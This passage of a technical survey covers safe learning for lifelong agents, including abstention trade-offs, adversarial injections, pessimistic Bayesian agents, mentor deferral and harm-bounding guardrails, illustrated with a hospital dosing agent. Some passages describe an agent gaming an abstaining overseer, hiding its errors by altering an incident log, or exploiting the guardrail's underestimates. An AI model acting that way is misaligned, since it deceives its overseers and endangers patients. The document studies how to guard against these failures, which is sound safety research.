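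The gap can be much larger. Suppose a treatment is safe only for patients who meet every condition in some unknown subset of n conditions. Li and colleagues note that an ordinary learner can answer "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain and make at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes against roughly a million abstentions. All of the ordinary learner's mistakes consist of calling a safe treatment unsafe, so if withholding the treatment is a correctable error, it never makes a safety-critical one. The KWIK learner may need so many more abstentions because it treats both kinds of wrong answer as equally serious.

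In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study the cases in between, where the learner may make a fixed number of mistakes and has to minimise its abstentions. Allowing one mistake reduces the 1,023 abstentions to 43. Suppose the learner has not yet made its mistake and has D abstentions left, starting at 43. If at most D + 1 hypotheses disagree with the majority, it answers with the majority. If it is wrong, only those D + 1 remain, and D abstentions are enough to find the correct one without another mistake. If more than D + 1 disagree, it abstains, which removes at least D + 2 hypotheses. This works for up to 1,035 hypotheses. However, the one mistake may still kill a patient, and an adversary can choose which patient the learner gets wrong.

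A learner needs more observations when outcomes are random. According to Li and colleagues, it needs up to (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) observations to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, and it abstains until then. To estimate a drug's rate of fatal reactions to within one in a thousand with 99% confidence, it would need up to about 2.6 million observations, all from patients whom someone else had given the drug.

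When patients arrive in random order, abstentions can be very rare. When learning a cut-off, the learner abstains on a patient only if no earlier patient on the same side had a reading closer to the true cut-off. At most two of the first t patients are the closest on their side, and because the order is random, the latest patient is one of them with probability at most 2/t. Summing these probabilities over a million patients gives at most 29 expected abstentions, with no wrong answers, even if the cut-off can be any real number.

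### Injected inputs

An adversary that picks every patient can destroy this result by always choosing one from the undecided range. In 2023, Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed a model between these two extremes. Before the first round, the adversary fixes a distribution of ordinary patients and a true rule from the learner's class. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether the round is clean or injected.
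2. In a clean round, the patient is a random draw from the ordinary distribution. In an injected round, the adversary picks any patient it likes.
3. The learner answers "safe" or "dangerous", or abstains.
4. The learner sees the right answer, which follows the true rule even for injected patients.

Wrong answers count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only in clean rounds, where the adversary has not injected the patient. The adversary may inject as many patients as it likes. In the hospital, these could be records that an intruder has written or patients of a kind the ward rarely treats. The learner never finds out which rounds were clean, so it cannot tell how many of its abstentions count against it.

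For cut-offs, injection does not change the bound. Injected patients can only shorten the list of hypotheses, so the learner still abstains on at most 29 ordinary patients and never gives a wrong answer.

Other classes with the same VC dimension of 1 are much harder. Suppose patients come in four million equally common genetic types, and exactly one type cannot tolerate the drug. Without injected patients, a learner that answers only when it is certain will abstain on about 787,000 of the first million patients. Each time it answers for a new type instead, it has at least a one in four million chance of being wrong. To keep the expected number of wrong answers to 0.01, it can answer for at most 40,000 of those 787,000.

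Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove a general limit for learners that do not know the ordinary distribution. They construct a class with VC dimension 1 for which, whatever the learner and for every a between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either

at least Tᵃ/32 expected wrong answers, or at least T^(1−a)/2 expected abstentions on clean rounds.

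For a million rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

| a | Wrong answers and abstentions, constants set to one | Minimum with the proved constants |
|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 31 wrong answers or 500 abstentions |
| **1/4** | 32 and 32,000 | 1 wrong answer or 16,000 abstentions |
| **0** | 1 and 1,000,000 | 0.03 wrong answers or 500,000 abstentions |

The last row matters most for safety. A hospital might want an expected total of 0.01 fatal answers, which is below the 0.03 threshold. For a class this hard, any learner that guarantees this must abstain on half a million ordinary patients in the worst case.

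In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) use an argument by Edelman and Goel to explain why the trade-off arises. For a = 1/2, the argument divides the million patients into 1,000 groups of 1,000. Each group has its own 1,000 types, exactly one of which is dangerous. One group, picked at random, is the ordinary stream, and the adversary has injected all the others. A learner that answers "safe" for every new type misses the dangerous one whenever it turns up, which makes about 630 wrong answers in all. A learner that abstains until it has found the dangerous type abstains on about 430 patients in every group, including the ordinary one. For a = 1/4, there are 32 groups of about 32,000. The types form a tree, with each group branching off the previous group's dangerous type, which keeps the VC dimension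 at 1.

### How close learners come to the limit

Yu and Blanchard also gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension d without knowing the ordinary distribution. Over T rounds, it gives on the order of T^(3a) wrong answers and, apart from logarithmic factors, d²T^(1−a) abstentions, for a up to 1/3. If d = 1 and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, choosing a to make the two bounds equal gives about 32,000 of each in a million rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduce the orders to Tᵃ and dT^(1−a), which lowers the balanced figure to 1,000 of each. Apart from constant factors, no algorithm can improve on this for classes in general.

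Their algorithm tracks *unresolved* patients, those whose right answers the learner could not have worked out from all the other patients. In a simplified version of the genetic types example, set up for a million rounds, it abstains on the first 335 new types and then starts answering "safe" for new ones. By then, so many doubtful cases have turned out safe that the next one probably will too. A wrong answer resolves nearly all the earlier cases at once, and the learner must then go through another few hundred doubtful cases before it risks answering again. This limits wrong answers to a few thousand.

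Knowing the ordinary distribution helps enormously. In that case, Blanchard and colleagues prove for every β > 0 that a learner can keep to

at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) wrong answers and at most 2T/β expected abstentions on clean rounds.

With d = 1 and β = 1,000,000, these limits are 48 wrong answers and two abstentions. For cut-offs, this learner keeps guessing while the undecided range is wide. It abstains only when an ordinary patient has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling in that range, because anyone found there is almost certainly an injected patient. Forty-eight potential overdoses are still too many for a hospital. The formula guarantees less than one wrong answer only when β is below 1/3, and then its limit on abstentions is more than six times the number of patients. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with the example of computers that guess which way a program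 will branch, where a wrong guess only wastes time.

The bounds for an unknown distribution also assume that the adversary fixes all its injections in advance, but the dosing agent's earlier decisions affect which patients come back. Against an adversary that adapts, Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar trade-off only for classes with additional structure. For linear rules on p measurements, the bound on abstentions includes the factor p⁵ log⁵ T, which alone is about 16 million with two measurements and a million patients. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether anything comparable is possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

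The guarantee also requires ordinary patients to come from the same distribution throughout, which is a difficulty for a lifelong agent. If the hospital opens a ward for premature infants, the infants can count only as injected patients in the model. The guarantee then permits the agent to abstain on every infant for as long as it runs.

### When abstaining hides the answer

So far the learner has seen the right answer after abstaining, but often it will not. For example, if it withholds a drug, nobody may ever find out whether the drug would have been safe.

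The agreement rule then stops working. A learner that follows it sees the right answer only when all its hypotheses already agree, so the answer never eliminates any of them, and the learner abstains on the same patients forever. To learn anything, it has to answer while it may still be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner that sometimes guesses can achieve nearly the same trade-off with hidden answers, though with an extra term of order d log³ T in the abstentions.

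An agent that acts is usually in this position. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, model it as a choice in each round between committing and abstaining. Committing means following a policy the agent learned earlier. It earns a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. The input is a list of n numbers, and its distance from a fixed point, the origin, measures how unfamiliar it is. Three assumptions make learning possible:

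- Committing has a positive expected reward at the origin.
- Moving a distance r changes the expected reward of committing by at most Lr. This is a *Lipschitz* condition, and it is similar to local generalization.
- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Regret is how much worse the agent does than one that always knows which of the two options is better. Liaw and Plaut first show that caution is necessary. If the average distance of the inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone.

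They also show that caution is not always enough. Suppose that every input in a run of a million rounds lies at distance one million, and that L is 1. Committing may earn 1 every time or lose 999,999 every time, and the agent cannot tell which without trying. It may lose 999,999 if it tries once, or give up a million if it never tries. Either way, its worst-case regret is roughly as large as the total reward available.

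### A region that is safe to explore

The algorithm by Liaw and Plaut tests only inputs that are close enough to the origin:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divide it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. Abstain on every input outside the cubes that touch this ball.
3. Inside these cubes, commit and keep an average of the rewards in each cube.
4. Once the data show that committing in a cube does harm, even after a generous allowance for chance and for variation within the cube, abstain there permanently.

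For a million rounds with L = 1, the radius is 13.8, so the expected loss from a single decision is at most about 14. A good decision gains at most 1. A loss of that size is tolerable over a million rounds, so Liaw and Plaut count it as bad but not catastrophic.

The agent may repeat a harmful decision many times before it stops, which is reasonable when the losses are sums of money but not when each loss is an injured patient. With one measurement, and with the noise level and the constants in the proof set to one, the algorithm stops committing in a cube after about 230 commitments if each loses 1 on average. If the average loss is 10, it stops after about three.

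Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and the last factor is the chance that an input lies outside the ball. The total is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, because the ball eventually contains almost all of them. This can take a long time. If the chance of an input beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, the second term is still about 72,000 after a million rounds.

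An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With one measurement, and with L + σ² and all constants set to one, the bound's first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds, or 66 years at 1,000 decisions a day. With ten measurements, this takes about 10³⁹⁰ rounds. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Liaw and Plaut do not expect further work to remove the dependence on n entirely. The algorithm also needs L, σ² and T as inputs.

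As in the setting with a mentor, doubling the horizon at each restart removes the need to know T. But the safe region grows with the horizon, so the largest loss the agent will risk also grows without limit. Given enough time, it will commit at least once on any input. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because a sufficiently long run can make up for any loss. But in the dosing example, a death is irreparable however long the run. A hospital could limit the expected harm of each decision by fixing the radius permanently, but then the agent could never learn to treat patients outside the region.

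### Starting from a safe policy or known constraints

Other methods treat safety as a constraint, so no amount of reward can compensate for harm. In a *constrained decision process*, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference.

If the designer knows exactly which actions are forbidden, software can check each action before the agent takes it, as in a pump that cannot deliver more than a set dose. The agent then has nothing to learn about safety, so the "Heaven or Hell" problem disappears. This is the strongest protection against single violations if the designer's list is complete.

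When the agent has to learn the constraint, a safe fallback policy can help. Liaw and Plaut describe a group of such methods, which generally assume that the maximum violation in any one step is known and that the fallback policy satisfies the constraint by a known margin. The agent can use this margin to explore. Suppose the limit on expected harm is 1% per decision, the hospital's usual policy causes 0.4%, and an untested action causes harm of at most 1. The agent can then try untested actions on about 0.6% of decisions without breaking the limit on average.

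That amounts to about 6,000 experiments in a million decisions, and any of them might be fatal. The constraint still holds because it applies to an expected value. If the margin were one in a hundred million, the agent could try an untested action only about once in a hundred million decisions. The guarantees usually weaken in inverse proportion to the margin, so a stricter limit comes with a weaker guarantee.

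Conservative bandits, a related group of methods, require the agent to do nearly as well as a known baseline. In the version by Wu and colleagues (2016), the agent's total reward must stay above a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned, so an agent that has built up a surplus can take more risks. This is sensible when the reward is money, but an agent that has saved a hundred patients should not be allowed to take more risks with the next one because of that record.

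Bou Ammar and colleagues (2015) add safety constraints to lifelong learning, which they treat as a series of separate control tasks instead of one continuous run. The designer sets the constraints, and each policy must satisfy them while the learner transfers knowledge between tasks. The learner's regret is provably sublinear, but this bound applies only to the sum over tasks.

| Method | What it limits in a single action | What it limits in total |
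|---|---|---|
| **Known constraints, checked before each action** | Forbids it, if the list is complete | All forbidden actions |
| **Constrained process with a safe fallback** | Nothing, since it assumes a maximum violation | Expected cost |
| **Conservative bandits** | Nothing | Shortfall from the baseline |
| **Safe lifelong policy search** | Only what the designer's constraints rule out | Regret over all tasks |
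| **Liaw and Plaut** | Expected loss of at most about L ln T | Regret |

Only the known constraints prevent every forbidden action. The learning methods all allow some harmful actions in order to find out what is harmful.

### When doing nothing is harmful

An agent that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, so it would satisfy any limit on wrong answers. A hospital therefore also needs to know how often the agent abstains on patients it should treat. Sublinear regret rules out permanent abstention in the long run, but a bound that takes 66 years to become informative would allow the agent to abstain on every patient until then.

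All these models also assume that abstaining is harmless. For an insulin pump, Plaut's safe fallback should be to deliver insulin at the patient's usual background rate, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours if the pump stops. Even that rate may be wrong if the patient has a fever. A language-model agent that quits halfway through a task may also leave something in a dangerous state.

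If abstaining carries a small risk, the best balance between answering and abstaining changes. Suppose each wrong answer kills with probability 0.1 and each abstention with probability 0.0001. With constants set to one, the expected number of deaths in a million rounds is

0.1 × Tᵃ + 0.0001 × T^(1−a).

This gives about 100 deaths both at a = 1/2, where almost all come from wrong answers, and at a = 0, where almost all come from abstentions. The minimum is at a = 1/4, with about three deaths from each cause. In general, if a wrong answer causes a death with probability w and an abstention does so with probability h, the minimum total is 2√(whT). This grows with the length of the run, so no choice of a keeps the lifetime total below a fixed bound.

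The calculation is also too optimistic, because it leaves out injected patients. Abstaining on them carries no penalty in the model, but a real patient with an unusual condition can die of neglect. If committing and abstaining can both be arbitrarily harmful and the agent has no information about either, it faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again. The designer then has to provide a fallback for each kind of emergency and state how long each fallback remains safe.

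### Overseers that abstain

The same questions arise when the abstaining system is the agent's supervisor. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, aim to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. AISI asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and says it knows of no prior work on this. Such a method is desirable partly because an adversary may be able to influence the overseer as well as the agent. AISI suggests starting with selective versions of existing methods, such as a debate in which the judge may decline to decide.

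Letting a model abstain from difficult questions also keeps its answers to them out of the training data, and the overseer might learn most from those answers. AISI therefore wants methods that let agents abstain while the overseer still learns as much as possible.

The results on hidden answers are mildly encouraging, because a learner that gets no feedback when it abstains can still achieve nearly the same trade-off. But that learner finds out the correct answer whenever it doesn't abstain. An overseer may never find out, because it is used where people cannot easily check the answers. The supervised agent also influences which questions the overseer sees, much as an adaptive adversary would.

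A regret bound would also have to specify whether an action goes ahead when the overseer abstains. If it does, an agent with harmful aims can look for questions on which the overseer will abstain. If it doesn't, an adversary that can trigger abstention can stop the agent from doing anything useful, including treating a patient who cannot wait.

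## Bayesian methods that act on the worst plausible hypothesis

If a learner answers only when all its hypotheses agree, a far-fetched hypothesis can block an answer as easily as a well-supported one. A Bayesian learner can give far-fetched hypotheses less influence. It starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis and, after each observation, multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. The new weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior*. In several proposals for safe agents, the agent ignores hypotheses with very little posterior weight and acts on the most pessimistic of the rest.

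### Three hypotheses about a new drug

Suppose the dosing agent has to decide whether to give a new antibiotic to a patient with weak kidneys. It has three hypotheses about such patients.

| Hypothesis | Risk of death | Weight now | Weight after nine unharmed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The kidneys clear the drug normally** | 0.1% | 90% | 92.0% |
| **The kidneys clear it slowly** | 0.5% | 8% | 7.9% |
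| **The drug builds up to a toxic level** | 30% | 2% | 0.08% |

Suppose the agent may decide on its own to give the drug if the risk is at most 1%. The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 0.73%, so an agent that relies on averages gives the drug.

A pessimistic agent first decides which hypotheses are plausible. It goes through them from most to least likely and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. With α = 5%, it drops the third hypothesis, which leaves a worst risk of 0.5%, so it gives the drug. With α = 0.1%, it keeps all three, finds a worst risk of 30%, and asks the pharmacist. If the pharmacist then treats nine such patients without harm, the third hypothesis falls below the threshold and the agent can treat the tenth patient alone.

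### Why an agent should not try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that eventually learns the best policy wherever it is would be dangerous, so a hospital could not safely use one to avoid pessimism. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current position. Value means expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. This requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret, since even an agent in a trap can satisfy it.

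Under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues use this word because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its normal ability. For the dosing agent, the event could be a hundredfold overdose, which it will eventually order unless something, such as a pump with a fixed limit, makes that impossible.

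The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent orders a hundredfold overdose only three times, although it keeps getting opportunities to order more.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the fourth such order and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never places the fourth order, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up a value of 1, and the gap between its own value and the best available value never closes. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal.

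The same argument applies to every computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, so the agent has to try all of them infinitely often. If one course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 tries.

The third step requires the "No Heaven" assumption, under which no policy in the true environment has a value approaching 1. An agent certain of near-maximal reward forever would have nothing to gain from experiments. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital, where no policy saves every patient. Cohen and colleagues add that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

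A designer can avoid the result by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, may stop exploring once the likely gains no longer justify the risk, and Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. But when Mentee acts alone, it maximises average reward over the posterior, so it may take an action even if it sees a small chance that the action carries a 30% risk.

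### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace this average with a worst case. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Rank the possible models of the world by posterior weight, and keep the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each policy, find the lowest value it has under any of these models. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
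3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and calculate what the mentor would earn. Defer to the mentor if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

The environment may contain traps, may never repeat a state and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The main requirement is that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If they do, then in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor.

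The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, however long it runs. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof compares that environment with a copy in which everything is the same until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The number c is the prior weight of the copy divided by w.

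As long as E has not happened, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true environment, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. While the copy is among the models the agent keeps, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

The agent could wrongly drop the hypothesis that matches the true environment if misleading observations reduce its weight too much. This is unlikely, because the chance that a true hypothesis's weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior value is at most δ. In the drug example, suppose the third hypothesis is true. Its weight falls from 2% to 0.08% only if nine patients in a row escape harm, which has a 4% chance.

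The designer does not need to describe E, but the class of models must include the copy. If c and w are both one in a thousand, keeping the lifetime risk to 1% requires extreme pessimism, with β at least 1 − 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter point out that the designer can raise w by letting the mentor make the first N decisions. This does not raise c, because the copy gains weight at the same rate as the true environment. If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight and E takes 30 bits to describe, c is about one in a billion, whatever the agent observes.

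The hospital must also define E carefully. In the theorem, an event depends on the history up to and including the latest action. If E is a patient's death, the agent can satisfy the theorem by handing over to the mentor after the patient has died. The hospital should therefore make E the order for a hundredfold overdose. The mentor may also cause E under the theorem. Once the pharmacist has ordered one such overdose, the event has a precedent, but "a second such order" is still a new event with its own c.

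### Delegative reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter do not prove how quickly their agent catches up with its mentor or stops asking. Kosoy proves such rates for delegative reinforcement learning, but in a much smaller setting with N hypotheses and a finite number of states and actions. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

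1. They never take an action that destroys long-term value by entering a trap.
2. They take the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed ε.

The first condition is strict because it allows no slips. The second is weak because an advisor who acts at random can satisfy it where no action is dangerous. As before, the designer has to specify that a patient's death counts as a trap.

The agent divides time into periods of T steps and works as follows:

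1. At the start of each period, draw a hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior weights, and follow the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, delegate the decision.
3. After each step, update the weights and discard every hypothesis whose weight is below η.

A single plausible hypothesis is therefore enough to stop the agent from acting alone. The method works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. Each delegation also gives the agent at least order ηε of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

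The agent may discard the true hypothesis, but the chance of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1), however long the agent runs. With three hypotheses, setting η = 0.5% keeps this chance to at most 1%. If ε is 10% and the constant in the bound is one, the agent delegates about 2,200 times over its lifetime. This is a useful lifetime guarantee against traps for a problem this small.

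Low regret is harder to achieve. Kosoy discounts later rewards, so that roughly the first h decisions matter. The total regret is of order h^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). These rates require η to shrink as h^(−1/4) and T to grow as h^(1/4), so the designer has to choose the horizon in advance. An agent with a longer horizon has more to lose from a trap, so it has to keep unlikely hypotheses for longer and ask more questions about them. If the hospital sets the agent up for three years and then keeps it running, the original chance of discarding the true hypothesis remains, and so does the expected loss from it.

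The constants in the regret bound also matter. With three hypotheses, two actions, ε = 10% and a horizon of a million decisions, the bound is about 31% of the maximum reward, assuming that the unspecified constant is one and that repairable errors lose no reward. The bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 1,024 hypotheses, it falls below 100% only when the horizon exceeds about 10²⁰ decisions.

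### Imitating a mentor during a single run

An agent that only copies its mentor does not need a model of the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) requires only that the mentor's policy be on a known, possibly infinite, list. The mentor may act partly at random, and neither the mentor nor the environment has to restart. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed repeated episodes, which suits a driving agent that can start over after every crash.

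The imitator keeps the plausible models of its mentor, using the same α rule as in the drug example. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

Suppose two models of the pharmacist are plausible. In the first, the pharmacist gives a full dose with probability 0.7 and a half dose with probability 0.3. In the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator gives a full dose with probability 0.4, gives a half dose with probability 0.3, and asks the pharmacist with the remaining probability of 0.3.

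If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given order on its own than the pharmacist is to give it. Asking the pharmacist adds at most 0.3 times the pharmacist's probability of giving that order. So at this step, no order is more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be if the pharmacist were acting, and an order the pharmacist would never give has zero probability.

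Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the imitator asking the mentor for help goes to zero and that the imitator's policy approaches the mentor's. They also bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the mentor had acted throughout, and this bound doesn't require knowing which events are dangerous.

In one example of the method, a travel agency recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee who normally makes the recommendations. A client leaves for good once the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own.

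With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked on roughly 4% of those steps. The test favoured the method because the employee's true policy was always among the models, whereas a real pharmacist's policy is much harder to describe.

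Copying also limits how good the agent can become, since a perfect imitator repeats the pharmacist's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

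*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's actions. For each proposed action, the guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The hypotheses, which the paper calls theories, describe both the observations and the probability of harm.

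If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. In the drug example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0004 and 0.006, so it uses the third hypothesis and a risk of 30%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the risk under the selected hypothesis is at least the true risk, but they don't prove how many observations are enough. After nine unharmed patients, the first hypothesis has the highest product, so the guardrail uses a risk of 0.1%, which is a fifth of the true risk if the second hypothesis is correct.

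For a lifelong agent, whose observations are not independent, Bengio and colleagues use the α rule and take the highest risk under any plausible theory. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this maximum is at least the true risk for every action at every step of an endless run. The guarantee does not require future patients to resemble past ones.

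For the new antibiotic, the hospital has to allow for the least likely hypothesis being true. That hypothesis has a prior weight of 2%, so δ = 1% requires α to be below 0.02%. The guardrail then blocks the drug until the pharmacist has treated 14 patients without harm, compared with nine when α was 0.1%. A simpler bound divides the highest product by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In this example it gives 30, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

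The guarantee limits how often the risk estimates are too low, but harm can still happen when they are correct. To keep the total risk over a million decisions to 2%, the hospital could allow a 1% chance that the estimates are too low and a one in a hundred million chance of harm from each decision.

The method can also handle certain hypotheses that no data can distinguish. Suppose one theory defines "harm" as an injury to a patient, and another defines it as an injury recorded in the incident log. Both theories fit equally well as long as the log is accurate. An agent that avoided only recorded injuries could hide its errors by altering the log. Bengio and colleagues show that, with high probability for small α, both theories remain plausible until the log first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

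### Errors that no plausible hypothesis allows for

These methods can respond to a danger only if at least one plausible hypothesis assigns it appreciable probability. Otherwise, the agent cannot foresee the error. The pessimistic agent assigns the action no lower value, the delegating agent has no reason to delegate, the imitator has no model of a mentor who would avoid the action, and the guardrail detects no excessive risk.

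The upper bound on harm can miss rare deaths, such as those caused by an unknown genetic variant that makes a standard dose fatal to one patient in 200,000. A hypothesis can allow for unexplained deaths at this rate without identifying the variant. If such a hypothesis is true and remains plausible, the bound includes those deaths, even though the agent cannot tell which patients will die. The bound is wrong if every plausible hypothesis rules out such deaths. The theorems exclude this case, with high probability, by assuming that the prior includes the true hypothesis.

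| Method | What the hypotheses must include | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Pessimistic agent** | The true environment and the mentor's policy | w is zero, so the theorem gives no limit on the risk |
| **Delegative reinforcement learning** | The true environment, paired with the advisor's true policy | The agent treats a trap as safe, or rules out every hypothesis |
| **Online imitation** | The mentor's policy | The agent gives orders that the mentor would never give |
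| **Harm bounds** | The true theory, including how harm arises | The upper bound is below the true risk |

More data can make the problem worse. Suppose the antibiotic kills half the patients who also take a certain heart drug, and one patient in 10,000 takes both. None of the three hypotheses includes this interaction. If the risk for everyone else is 0.1%, the first hypothesis fits the data almost perfectly and eventually gets nearly all the weight. The agent then estimates a 0.1% risk for a patient taking both drugs, when the real risk is 50%.

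Bengio and colleagues note that, when the truth is outside the hypothesis class and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. These theories predict the data best overall, but they may predict rare, dangerous cases poorly.

Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem in principle by including every world model of a very general computable kind in the class. A hospital could not compute with such a class. Any class small enough to use will leave out much of medicine, and probably some dangers that a competent pharmacist would know about. Online imitation is less demanding because its hypotheses only have to include the pharmacist's behaviour.

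### Partial hypotheses and password games

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Appel, relaxes the requirement that a hypothesis describe the world completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. For example, one hypothesis could be that the antibiotic's risk is at most 0.1% for patients who take no other drugs, with no restriction on the risk for everyone else. This hypothesis can be true even if nobody has discovered the interaction with the heart drug. The agent would treat patients on other drugs as potentially at risk.

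Such a hypothesis provides little guidance where it does not settle how risky the actions are. If both giving and withholding a drug could be fatal, the agent faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again.

AISI calls for a trap-aware agnostic regret bound, which would address the same weakness because it must hold even when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. AISI proposes password-guessing games as the standard test but doesn't specify their rules. In a simple version, the right password gives a reward on every later day, and a wrong one locks the agent out forever. With 1,024 possible passwords and no hint, a guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right, so the agent needs a source of information such as a mentor.

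A mentor who enters the password for a few days solves the problem if the password never changes. But suppose it changes every Monday and all the agent's hypotheses describe a fixed password. By Sunday, the agent is confident of the old password, and on Monday it locks itself out. A satisfactory algorithm would have to detect that its hypotheses may be inadequate before it locks itself out. It would also have to start acting alone at some point, since an agent that asks the mentor every day would be useless.

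An agent that cannot learn exactly what people care about may still be able to find lower and upper bounds on the true reward. AISI asks whether these bounds can be tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

### The cost of computation

Calculating a posterior over a few hypotheses is easy, but the number of hypotheses doubles with each unknown yes/no fact. If 30 such facts about a drug are unknown, there are about a billion combinations. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only for very simple classes of hypotheses. They present it as a model for practical approximations and expect it to benefit from any general progress in Bayesian computation.

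Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before the agent has to act. A second network could help find the most cautious plausible theory. But they warn that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, and that the estimates will contain errors. An agent supervised by the guardrail might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorems do not cover these errors, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for them.

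As a more fundamental solution, AISI asks for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows both optimal planning and the calculation of regret in time polynomial in the length of the hypotheses' descriptions. Such a prior would allow proofs about agents that can run on actual hardware.

### Excessive caution

Pessimism can also make an agent useless. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes/no features, and its average reward depends on which of these features the machine rewards. All 1,024 possible combinations are equally likely at first. The machine explodes if any single reward exceeds a limit, so seeking higher rewards conflicts with safety.

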